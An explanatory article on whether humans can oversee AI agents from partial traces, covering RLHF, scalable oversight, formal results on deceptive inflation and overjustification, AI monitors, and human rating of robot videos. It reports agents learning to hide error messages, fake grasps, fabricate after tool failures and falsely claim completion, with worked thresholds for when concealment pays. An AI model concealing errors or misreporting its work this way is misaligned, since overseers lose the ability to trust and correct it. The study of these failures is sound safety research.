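# Can humans oversee agents whose behavior they can only watch?

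## What does it mean to oversee an agent only by watching it?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, in software or through a robot body. Researchers have not agreed on one definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or messaging other agents. An older description comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that acts over a series of time steps. At each step it takes an action, such as a motor movement or a keystroke, and receives an observation, such as a camera image. The agent's policy is the rule that sets the probability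 of each possible next action, based on everything the agent has done and observed so far.

A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run, whether or not anyone saw it. The overseer is the person who judges, approves, corrects or stops the agent. The overseer sees a trace, which may be a video, a log, a set of screenshots or a written summary. The trace nearly always holds less than the trajectory. For example, a camera films a robot from one side, and a summary of a day's programming leaves out most of the day. Under this partial observation, two runs that differ in important ways can look the same. The gap between trace and trajectory is growing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes the company's frontier models as able to work for hours, days or weeks without intervention.

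People watch agents for three purposes. During training, a person rates samples of behavior, and a learning algorithm shifts the agent toward the behavior that rated well, so a mistaken rating can affect everything the agent does later. While an agent is working, a person can approve its actions one at a time, or let it run and interrupt when something looks wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn that off. After the agent finishes, a person can review its work, which in software usually means reading a pull request, a set of proposed changes, before the changes are added to the main program. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others, because someone who reliably picks the better of two videos may still be too slow to stop an agent from deleting a file.

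### Judging results and judging steps

Outcome-based oversight judges an agent by its visible result, while process-based oversight judges the steps it took. Ought, a research group that built an AI research assistant, uses the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of relying on process. Engineers had no record of near-identical telescopes to go by, but they expected it to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan. Ought argues for supervising process because outcomes in long-range work such as forecasting or policy arrive too late to learn from, and because a capable system will eventually find ways to game any outcome measure that does exist. It also concedes that systems trained end to end on results beat more structured ones in computer vision and language processing, which it treats as the main point against its position.

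*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, a theoretical paper from 2025, defines process supervision as a reward for each step and outcome supervision as a single total reward for the whole run. Outcome supervision supplies less information, because the total doesn't show where a bad step occurred or distinguish an agent that reasoned well from one that blundered halfway and still reached the right answer.

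Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often language models reach correct answers through wrong reasoning. They trained models on grade-school math problems, some by rewarding correct final answers and others by having them imitate solutions written by people. The final answers were wrong about equally often, 23.5% of the time with outcome training and 22.3% with imitation, so an overseer who checked only the answers would have rated the two approaches as nearly equal. But when human annotators read the reasoning behind the *correct* answers, they found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions, against 11.4% of the imitator's. These figures are noisy. The 19.8% could be as low as 7.9% or as high as 31.7%, depending on whether both annotators had to agree that a step was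 wrong. Stronger versions of the two methods showed a similar gap, 12.4% against 3.8%. The models and their error rates are long obsolete, but checking only the answers would miss wrong steps behind correct answers in any model.

### How watching became a training signal

Most reinforcement learning before 2017 relied on a reward function, a formula that scores what the agent does. Games supply one in the form of points. Nobody knows how to write a good one for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A person could score the behavior directly, but an agent may need thousands of hours of practice, and no one can sit through that. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got around this by having people judge a small sample and training a second model to predict their judgments. The method is now known as reinforcement learning from human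 feedback, or RLHF. It has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment, at first at random, and produces trajectories.
2. Software cuts pairs of clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, from those trajectories and sends them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell".
3. A reward model, which is a neural network that scores behavior, adjusts to fit all the choices so far. The agent then trains to earn a high score from the reward model.

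The software favors pairs of clips on which several copies of the reward model disagree, because a rater's answer on those pairs should improve the model most. The written instructions tell raters to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only events they saw in it.

The link between a choice and a score is a formula. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two clips, and $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the score that the reward model gives to the observation and action at moment $t$. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

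$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

Suppose the scores in the first clip add up to 2 and those in the second to 1. Then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so the probability that a person prefers the first clip is $7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72)$, or about 73%. Only the difference between the totals matters, so clips with totals of 12 and 11 give the same 73%. In chess ratings, a difference in points similarly corresponds to a chance of winning. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

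Taken literally, the formula implies that people almost never err on easy pairs. At a gap of 10, the chance of picking the worse clip is about 1 in 22,000. But real raters sometimes hit the wrong key even when the pair is obvious, and one such slip would have a large effect on the reward model, which could account for it only by shrinking a gap that was correct. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Random answers are split evenly between the two clips, so the prediction becomes 0.9 times the formula's value plus 0.05. The 73% above drops to about 71%, and no prediction can go above 95% or below 5%. This adjustment accounts for slips but not for an error that most raters would make on the same clip, because the reward model fits a shared error exactly as it fits a shared preference.

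### What the 2017 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games, hiding the true score from the agent. A run with human raters used 700 comparisons on a robot task and 5,500 on a game. Raters averaged 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, or between 30 minutes and 5 hours per experiment, and gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. In the best-known result, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no standard reward function. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that this training took about 900 judgments, made in under an hour of a person's time, and about 70 hours of simulated practice.

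To see how much performance was lost by relying on human judgment, the researchers also ran the method with a synthetic rater, a program that always chose the clip with the higher true score. On the robot tasks, a human comparison was between half as useful as a synthetic one and equally useful. On most of the games, human raters did about as well as the program or slightly worse when both gave the same number of labels, and they often matched the program's results when it gave 40% fewer. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from labeling mistakes, disagreement between contractors who worked on the same run, or contractors labeling in bursts, which concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations. Small differences deserve little weight because each human result comes from a single run, while the synthetic results are averages of several.

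The large differences are more informative. In Qbert, where a character hops around a pyramid changing the color of its blocks, the agent with human raters never got past the first level. The agent with the synthetic rater eventually performed close to one trained on the real score. The researchers suspected that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to evaluate. If so, the problem was how much a person could make out from the clips. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's own account of the project, lists Breakout as a failure too.

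Human raters also did better than the synthetic rater on two tasks. For a four-legged robot called Ant, raters were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which turned out to help it learn to walk. In the racing game Enduro, raters gave credit for any progress toward passing another car, while the score counts only cars passed. The synthetic rater's judgments matched the score perfectly, but a person who understands the task can sometimes give better guidance than the score does.

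People also had to keep watching the agent throughout training. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start, the agent later reached situations that the comparisons didn't cover, and the reward model's scores there were unreliable. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any, which led to endless rallies.

Developers have since applied the same loop to language models far more capable than a simulated hopper, and the hope behind it has lasted. Christiano and colleagues wanted to solve tasks for which people "can only *recognize* the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it". Nobody on the project could have steered the robot's joints through a backflip, but anyone can tell whether it landed on its foot. In 2018 Leike and colleagues stated this hope as an explicit assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating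 an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. They noted that this fails when the whole output is a yes or a no, since checking the answer can then be as hard as working it out, although asking for an explanation as well usually makes evaluation the easier task again.

The assumption is about how hard the judging is, and it presumes that the overseer can see what needs judging. OpenAI had already raised doubts about this in 2017, when it warned that the method is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct and showed a robot hand that had learned only to appear to grasp an object.

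### Three ways a task outgrows the watcher

The most obvious problem is speed. The 2017 raters spent about as long on each answer as the two clips took to play, so they could keep up only because they saw such a small sample. Language models now write far faster than anyone reads. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model running on Cerebras hardware produces up to 750 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, which is roughly a page of text. People who review finished work face the same pressure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The company did not have to undo changes more often than before, so by this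 measure the lighter review had not yet done damage.

The number of variables is a separate problem that slowing the agent down does not solve. The standard versions of the 2017 robot tasks subtract points for large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because a human supervisor cannot directly see torque. Two robots can seem to run equally well on video while one strains its motors far harder. Dropping the variable was reasonable in a simulation, but on a physical machine, force wears out gears and injures people, and raters cannot see it even if they replay the video many times.

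A task can also become too hard to oversee because of poor legibility, meaning that a person can't easily work out from a trace what the agent did and why. This can happen even when the overseer can see every line and take as much time as they like. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which programmers with coding agents did better on an initial task but understood the resulting code less well. When they later had to extend that code without the agent, most of their advantage disappeared.

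### Where the term "scalable oversight" comes from

Researchers usually discuss these difficulties under the heading of scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term with the example of an office-cleaning robot. Its owner wants a result that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can inspect for hours after every practice run, so training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot trained this way may learn to sweep the mess under a rug. In this original sense of scalable oversight, the overseer can judge the work but doesn't have time to do so often enough. Amodei and colleagues therefore proposed ways to get more out of a limited number of careful evaluations.

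The meaning has since shifted from the cost of supervision toward the supervisor's ability. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, describes it as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) starts from human preferences that are hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. Hiring more inspectors would help with the 2016 problem but do little for the later ones, so most current proposals give the overseer help from AI. Cost remains a problem, though. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind expects that even if people could judge any single action of a very powerful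 model, judging all of them would be too expensive during training, and even more so once the model is in use.

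## What goes wrong when the overseer sees only part of what happened?

In 2017, a simulated robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object, where it only appeared to grasp the object. OpenAI dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues. The lines showed raters how far the hand was from the object, which had been hard to see in the video. Neither the raters' skill nor the training method changed. The fix was easy because someone had already noticed the trick and knew which fact was missing.

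Suppose a real grasp and a fake one produced exactly the same video. Even a clever rater with nothing else to go on would have to rate them alike. Collecting more ratings would average out careless mistakes, but even a million comparisons of identical videos would carry no information about which hand held the object. The ratings would not reward the real grasp over the fake, so if the fake were easier, the agent would probably learn it.

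*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ratings can put a worse action above the best one, not just tie them. An agent can take action A, B or C, and C is the best. C usually leads to a result that looks the same to the rater as B's, but it occasionally produces A's result, which looks different. If raters favor the look that B and C share, the agent learns B, because B produces that look every time. If they favor the look of A's result, the agent learns A. No way of rating the results teaches the agent to prefer C.

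### What training maximizes when the view is partial

Lang and colleagues built a mathematical model of RLHF with an overseer who sees only part of each run. An observation function $O$ turns a trajectory $\tau$ into the trace $O(\tau)$ that the overseer sees. The agent, by contrast, sees everything. On seeing a trace, the overseer forms a belief $B$, which gives a probability to each trajectory that might lie behind it. If $G(\tau)$ is what a trajectory is really worth to the overseer, then its apparent worth is the average over everything the overseer thinks may have happened:

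$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))\, G(\tau').$$

For example, a rater may watch the video of the robot hand and think there is an 80% chance that the hand is holding the object. If a real grasp is worth 10 and a miss is worth 0, the rater values the video at 8. Every run that produces this video then counts as an 8, including the misses.

The overseer compares traces by these apparent values, using the same preference formula as in ordinary RLHF. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average true value of the trajectories that a policy $\pi$ produces, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ for their average apparent value. Lang and colleagues prove that, when each trajectory always gives the same trace, ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons favors the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. Because the method is designed for a rater who sees everything, it treats apparent value as true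 value.

The agent doesn't have to intend any of this. In the AXRP podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, explains that the team deliberately left the agent's mental processes out of its definition of deception. Trial and error is enough if it leads the agent to behavior that makes people's beliefs less accurate and earns better ratings.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

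A run's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent worth exceeds its true worth, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which its true worth exceeds its apparent worth, again with a floor of zero. Averaging over a policy's runs gives the policy's two errors, $\overline{E}^+$ and $\overline{E}^-$. Lang and colleagues compare the policy that training selects with the policy that is truly best, and define two failures:

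- **Deceptive inflation:** the selected policy causes more overestimation than the best policy would, and it looks better than the best policy.
- **Overjustification:** the selected policy causes less underestimation than the best policy would, and it performs worse than the best policy.

Emmons illustrates both with a child whose parents have asked for a clean house. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room on every trip, so that the parents see it, is overjustification. The cleaning takes longer, and the parents, who are trying to watch television, would rather not see the broom.

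The paper's central result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that each trajectory always gives the same trace, that the policy RLHF selects is not truly optimal, and that the truly optimal policy is not one RLHF would select. Under these conditions, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For any policy, the gap between how good it looks and how good it is equals its overestimation minus its underestimation:

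$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \overline{E}^+(\pi) - \overline{E}^-(\pi).$$

The selected policy looks better than the best policy but performs worse, so its gap, apparent performance minus actual performance, must be larger. The overseer must therefore overestimate the selected policy more than the best policy, or underestimate it less. Greater overestimation of a policy that looks better is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation of a policy that performs worse is called overjustification.

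The theorem shows that, within the model, RLHF can fail only in these two ways. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and the theorem doesn't predict how often RLHF selects a bad policy or how much performance it loses.

### How suspicious must the overseer be?

The paper's main example shows when an agent benefits from hiding an error. The agent has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, software for running computations on graphics chips. The overseer sees only a log. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, install CUDA with normal logging, or install CUDA and discard any error messages. If it discards them, a successful installation still appears in the log, but a failed one does not.

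Working drivers are worth 1 and a working CUDA installation is worth another 10. A failed installation subtracts 5, and a failure that the agent hides subtracts a further $r$, because the overseer dislikes concealment.

| What happened | True worth | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped after the drivers | 1 | Drivers installed |
| CUDA installed, with or without suppression | 11 | Drivers and CUDA installed |
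| CUDA failed, error logged | −4 | Drivers installed, CUDA error |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −4 − r | Drivers installed |

Stopping early and hiding a failure leave the same log. Let $h$ be the probability that the overseer, on seeing that log, assigns to a hidden failure. The log's apparent worth is then

$$(1-h) \cdot 1 + h \cdot (-4-r) = 1 - h(5+r).$$

A failure that appears in the log has an apparent worth of −4. Suppression makes no difference when the installation succeeds, so the choice between logging and hiding depends only on the failures. Hiding looks better whenever $1 - h(5+r) > -4$, which rearranges to

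$$h < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

If the overseer counts a hidden failure as 1 unit worse than an open one, the threshold is 5/6. Hiding then benefits the agent unless the overseer is more than 83% sure that a missing line means a hidden failure, so an overseer who is 80% sure still trains the agent to hide errors. If the overseer counts the two as equally bad, hiding benefits the agent whenever the overseer is less than certain. If a hidden failure counts as 20 units worse, the threshold falls to 20%. Disliking concealment more helps only in proportion to the overseer's suspicion, because an overseer who never suspects a hidden failure never marks the agent down for one.

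Suppose the installation works half the time, the extra penalty is 1, and the overseer thinks a hidden failure is as likely as not. Normal logging is worth 3.5 on average and appears to be worth 3.5. Hiding errors is worth only 3.0 but appears to be worth 4.5, so RLHF selects it. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result of Lang and colleagues as an inequality. For a worse policy to win, the gap between its apparent and true value must exceed the best policy's gap by at least the performance it gives up. Here the extra gap is 1.5 and the lost performance is 0.5, so the inequality holds.

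More suspicion can lead to overjustification, where the agent chooses a worse action because the log will show that it hid nothing. When the installation has less than a one-in-three chance of working, the best policy is to install the drivers and stop, but the log then has no line for the installation, which makes a suspicious overseer distrust it. Suppose the chance of success is 10% and the overseer is 90% sure that a missing line means a hidden failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the overseer values it at −4.4. Attempting the installation with normal logging is worth −2.5, and the overseer values it correctly, so the agent learns to attempt an installation that fails nine times in ten.

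Trusting the agent more would not fix this case. Hiding errors always looks better to the overseer than stopping, because it leaves either the same log as stopping or a visible success. The agent doesn't learn to stop at any level of suspicion. It hides errors when suspicion is low and makes pointless attempts in the open when suspicion is high.

### Paying to be seen

In another example from the paper, the agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. Here, normal logging records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as no attempt. The agent can turn on verbose logging to prove that it succeeded, but that produces a long log that the overseer would rather not read.

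If the installation works half the time and the long log carries a penalty of 1, what the agent learns depends on whether the overseer thinks a silent log has more than a 30% chance of meaning the installation succeeded. Above 30%, the agent learns to skip installing NumPy and gets credit for work it didn't do. Below 30%, it learns to install NumPy with verbose logging. The best policy is to install NumPy quietly, but RLHF doesn't select it whatever probability the overseer assigns.

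Lang and colleagues count skipping NumPy as both deceptive inflation and overjustification. It meets both conditions for overjustification because an agent that never installs NumPy leaves no good work for the overseer to underestimate, and it performs worse. The formal definition is wider than the everyday idea of showing off good work. In simulations of the CUDA task, the agents changed their behavior at the predicted threshold. They also did so in the NumPy task, except in four settings where the theory predicted they would skip NumPy but they chose verbose logging instead.

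Overjustification is arguably the less worrying failure. Emmons described it to AXRP as a tax on being cautious about what an AI is doing. The same pressure that leads an agent to hide its failures also leads it to show people what it did well. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent might gladly accept some long logs.

### What the ratings cannot settle

Ordinary RLHF goes wrong partly because it assumes that the overseer saw everything. A learning system that knew exactly what the overseer believes on seeing each trace might be able to infer from the ratings what the overseer wants. Theorem 5.2 in the paper shows how much can be inferred this way.

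Unlimited comparisons reveal how much the overseer values each trace relative to the others. But the value of a trace is an average over the trajectories that could have produced it, and many sets of trajectory values have the same average. In the CUDA task, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the overseer thinks the two equally likely. Both are actually worth 11, so the average is 11, but it would also be 11 if success with normal logging were worth −78 and success with suppression were worth 100. A learning system that learned those values would train the agent to suppress errors, even though its model of what the overseer could see was exactly right. Lang and colleagues use the term *ambiguity* for the set of all changes to the trajectory values that leave every average the same.

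Sometimes the ratings leave no ambiguity about what each run is worth. In the model, a run's value is the sum of the rewards for the states it passes through, so runs that share states constrain each other's values. In the NumPy task, only two runs share a log, the one that stops after Python and the one that installs NumPy quietly. Every other run has its own log, and the ratings of those runs together determine the value of stopping. The average for the shared log then gives the value of the quiet installation. The ambiguity remains in the CUDA task because no other runs could separate a success with suppression from a success without it.

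As a proof of concept, Lang and colleagues built the overseer's beliefs into the reward-learning step and tested this method on both tasks. The overseer was a program, and the learning system received its exact choice probabilities. The extra penalties for concealment and for long logs were both 1.

| Task and chance of success | Overseer's belief about a silent log | Ordinary RLHF learns to | With beliefs modeled, it learns to | Best policy |
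|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% sure of a hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Install with normal logging |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% sure of a hidden failure | Install with normal logging | Stop after the drivers | Stop after the drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% sure of a quiet success | Skip NumPy | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% sure of a quiet success | Install with verbose logging | Install quietly | Install quietly |

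Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four cases, and the repaired version found it in three. The researchers attribute its success in the 10% CUDA case to luck, because ambiguity remained there too. The theory explains the other two successes, both in the NumPy task. The repair can work, but the evidence comes from two tiny tasks in which the researchers specified the overseer's beliefs themselves.

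### How realistic are the assumptions?

The preference formula assumes that raters' choices are noisy, but that how often a person picks one trace over another reveals exactly how much more the person values it. Emmons agreed on AXRP that this is a generous assumption. It makes the failure results more convincing, because they arise even with unusually informative raters, but it makes the repair less convincing, because the repair requires inferring exact values from people's choices. The example with actions A, B and C doesn't depend on this assumption.

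The repair also requires a correct model of what the overseer believes. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a limited error in the inferred values, though the limit can be loose if the beliefs barely separate the possible trajectories. When there is ambiguity, they have no such guarantee, and they construct a case in which values that fit the feedback perfectly lead to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF does.

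*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a rater's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program is simple or contains a security hole, because nobody looks at a log and assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events behind it. Lang and Forré propose treating a rating as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. If a rater praises the robot hand because they think it grasped the ball, the system should learn to reward grasping, not holding a hand in front of the camera.

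In one of their examples, an evaluator reviews four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one. Because the evaluator never knowingly rates a security hole, the feedback fits any opinion about security holes, including a liking for them. Adding a fifth piece with a hole that the evaluator does notice removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misreads the earlier piece. This works only if the system knows which features the evaluator believed were present. Lang and Forré relax that requirement by allowing a broader model that can express the evaluator's actual beliefs among others, and they suggest building one from a large pretrained AI model. The work is theoretical, and they did not test the proposal.

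The model also leaves out consequences that occur after the rating. *RLHS* (2025) treats these as a separate problem, in which people mispredict how an interaction with an AI system will turn out for them.

### An overseer who knows the agent

A partial view does not distort the average rating if the overseer knows the agent's policy exactly, understands the environment and reasons perfectly. The average rating, $J_{\text{obs}}$, then equals the policy's true average performance, $J$, because the overseer could work out that average without watching any runs. Runs that look alike would still get the same rating even when some went better than others, but the overestimates and underestimates would cancel out.

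Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and one reason is that the overseer's beliefs about the policy also help shape it. In the CUDA task, a trusting overseer trains an agent that hides errors. An overseer who finds this out should treat every missing log line as a hidden failure, so that the agent no longer benefits from hiding errors. Once the agent logs its errors again, that suspicion is out of date, but if the overseer relaxes, the agent benefits from hiding them again. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that the overseer has to find beliefs that produce an agent matching those beliefs. Raters also have to give their ratings before the final policy exists.

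*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that shares the human's goals but has to learn what they are. It proves that a person who knows the assistant's policy can keep well-calibrated beliefs even if the assistant interferes with what the person sees. Interference then makes the person less certain but not systematically wrong. But if the agent works in a room with no camera, the person's beliefs may be perfectly calibrated and still too vague to support useful feedback.

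An assistant's incentive to hide errors changes when it shares the human's goals. In one example, an assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine with logging turned off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, gaining 1 if CUDA works and losing 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment loses 0.5 on average, so the human does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the human runs the experiment only after a successful installation and gains 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its errors, because it benefits when the human decides well and gains nothing from a good rating.

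Even this assistant sometimes hides information. If it knows which CUDA versions work with a machine but cannot tell the human directly, its best move is to remove the incompatible versions from the list the human sees. It may also show a short summary instead of a long manual that the human is more likely to misread. Missing information is therefore weak evidence that an agent is working against its overseer.

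### Agents with a partial view of their own

Lang and colleagues assume that the agent knows everything that happened. Current agents often don't, because their tools can fail silently. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) finds that the type of fault affects an agent's honesty more than the choice of model does. When a broken tool returned partial data, agents made up answers up to 38% of the time, but when the tool refused outright, they mostly reported the failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) finds that agents asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Agents that received a clear failure signal reported it honestly, and adding one sentence that named a failure state to the prompt cut dishonest answers roughly tenfold.

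These reports mislead an overseer as much as a suppressed error message does, but the theory of Lang and colleagues doesn't explain them. The agents filled in information they lacked, and neither study shows that human ratings taught them to do this. The remedy is also simpler, because if a tool's failures are visible, both the agent and the overseer can see them.

### Adding a monitor that sees more

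Lang and colleagues suggest letting the overseer question the agent about what happened. This requires getting the agent to report what it knows, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent will report what the evaluator believes.

Li and colleagues instead train a separate AI monitor alongside the agent. They argue that belief models written by hand don't carry over to open-ended work in ordinary language, and that a capable agent can learn to get around a fixed monitor. The overseer still rates only the visible result, but the monitor reads the full trajectory and writes a critique of any deception it finds. A verifier (another AI model, supported by some automatic checks) then decides whether the trajectory supports the critique. If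 it does, training rewards the monitor and penalizes the agent.

Li and colleagues prove that honest behavior is the agent's best response under two main conditions. The expected penalty must exceed whatever the agent gains from the overseer's partial view, and the verifier's errors must be small enough that a correct critique still scores higher than a false one. They tested their method on role-playing, web search and online shopping, using models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. It reduced deception in role-playing by 26.0% more than the strongest alternative did, and raised the rate of success without deception by 15.3% in search and 39.8% in shopping. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one, but all of these models are far smaller than the leading ones.

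An overseer who sees the whole record can still misjudge it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that claim to have finished a task when the state of the system shows they haven't. On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps, these false claims made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signal completion. AI judges that read the trajectories often missed them, because they took a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work.

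## How well do people judge a robot's behavior from video?

People who watch the same robot video mostly agree on how well the robot did. For *BOT-Scale* (2026), a method of grading robots that handle objects, eight people rated 800 videos of ten tasks from 1 to 5. The correlation for a single rater was 0.821, where 1 would be perfect consistency, and agreement for the eight together was 0.951. Averaging their ratings helps because individual quirks cancel out, but a ninth rater would have added only about 0.003.

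Some of this agreement is easy to get, because the robot failed in 37% of the videos and telling a failure from a success is easier than ranking two successes. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. If a robot crushes something inside a closed box, eight viewers may well agree on a rating that is too high.

To check whether raters are right, researchers need something to compare their judgments with. In robotics this is often a progress score or a simulator's reward formula, and both leave out things that people notice.

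### What people see that scores leave out

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch et al., 2025) compared seven robot policies using evaluators at seven universities, who all had the same type of robot arm. An evaluator arranged a scene, made up a task, and ran two policies one after the other without knowing which policies they were. The evaluator then scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, chose the better policy, and explained the choice in writing.

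In 11% of the 612 comparisons, the evaluator either preferred the policy with the lower score or had a clear preference even though the scores were equal. The written explanations show what evaluators were reacting to when the scores were equal. In one case, both robots moved a computer mouse as asked, but one dropped it early and had to pick it up again. In another, both robots put a cup down on the table, then one returned to its starting position while the other kept grabbing the cup. In a third, both robots almost finished, but one needed several attempts and seemed to the evaluator to have got that far by chance.

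None of these choices looks like a mistake. The progress score records the most progress a robot made at any point, so it doesn't fall when the robot fumbles or keeps going after it should have stopped. When people state a preference, they can consider the whole run. In the terms used earlier, the score is closer to outcome-based oversight and the preference is closer to process-based oversight. Here, the same person provided both after watching the same run.

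Other explanations are harder to assess. Evaluators tended to prefer robots that moved decisively over sluggish ones. A decisive robot may be more reliable, or it may just be faster and rougher with objects, and the study has no independent measurement to show which. The published examples also all come from pairs with equal scores, so it is unclear why evaluators sometimes preferred the policy with the lower score. They may have chosen some of those policies by accident.

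The evaluators' choices were still good enough to rank the policies. About 100 comparisons produced a ranking close to the reference ranking, for which evaluators scored all seven policies on every task, 4,284 runs in total. A conventional test with 17 fixed tasks produced a ranking further from the reference. But the reference ranking is also based on people's progress scores, so the agreement shows that a small number of human judgments can predict a large number of them, but can't reveal an error that evaluators share. The evaluators also had more information than people who see only a video, because they ran the robots in person and could hear the arm and look at the scene from another side.

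A simulator can provide a standard for judging behavior that doesn't depend on what anyone saw. In *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), five volunteers helped train a simulated arm to open a window by comparing pairs of short animations, with a limit of 400 comparisons. The screen showed each animation's return above it, meaning the total reward it earned under the simulator's formula. Volunteers could use this number to break ties.

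The paper illustrates one kind of comparison in which most volunteers chose the clip with the lower return, even though they could see the numbers. Cao and colleagues explain that a movement can earn a high return and still look clumsy or indirect. They don't report how often volunteers made this choice overall, so the study shows only that people sometimes have a reason for preferring a clip with a lower return.

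This is understandable because the formula measures only positions. It combines how close the robot's hand is to the window handle with how close the handle is to its open position, and it has no term for smooth or direct movement. The return also depends on where a clip begins. A hand that starts next to the handle can collect more reward while fumbling than a hand that approaches efficiently from far away, though a volunteer judging the movement might prefer the efficient approach.

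Whether that volunteer is wrong depends on what the robot is for. Clumsiness may not matter if the robot only has to get the window open, but it probably does if the arm will work next to people. In 2017, raters' judgments of an agent playing the racing game Enduro also differed from the game's score, and the difference helped the agent.

Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *"Task Success" is not Enough*, collected 175 videos, many of which show a gripper reaching its goal in a way that nobody would want, such as handing someone scissors with the point toward them. This would count as a full success on a task-success score, but a viewer could see the problem. In another of their examples, a robot forces open a cabinet door. A viewer might notice that the robot pulled too hard, but could not tell from the video whether it damaged the hinge, because the damage may not show immediately.

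### When the rater is the problem

Some disagreements come from the rater. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) analyzed recordings of 50 people who scored agents continuously as the agents learned. Each person spent 5 minutes on a bowling game and 10 minutes each on a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek. These were simulated games rather than robot tasks, but the evaluators judged behavior as it happened, as someone watching a live robot would.

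Ji and Chen checked whether people were consistent by matching moments from one person's session with the most similar-looking moment at least 100 time steps away. The same person often gave the two moments very different scores. Plots for all 50 people suggest this was common, especially in the two longer games. Ji and Chen give no statistic for the size of the inconsistency, so the evidence is mostly visual.

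Ji and Chen think evaluators' standards shifted. Early in training, a person may reward an agent for exploring at all, but later expect it to head for the treasure and mark it down for wandering. Tiredness and lapses of attention probably contributed too.

The moments may also have been less alike than they looked. Each consisted of only three frames, but the evaluator had seen everything that came before. Searching an empty corner is sensible the first time and wasteful the third, even if the frames are identical. Some of the apparent inconsistency may therefore be good judgment based on information the frames don't contain.

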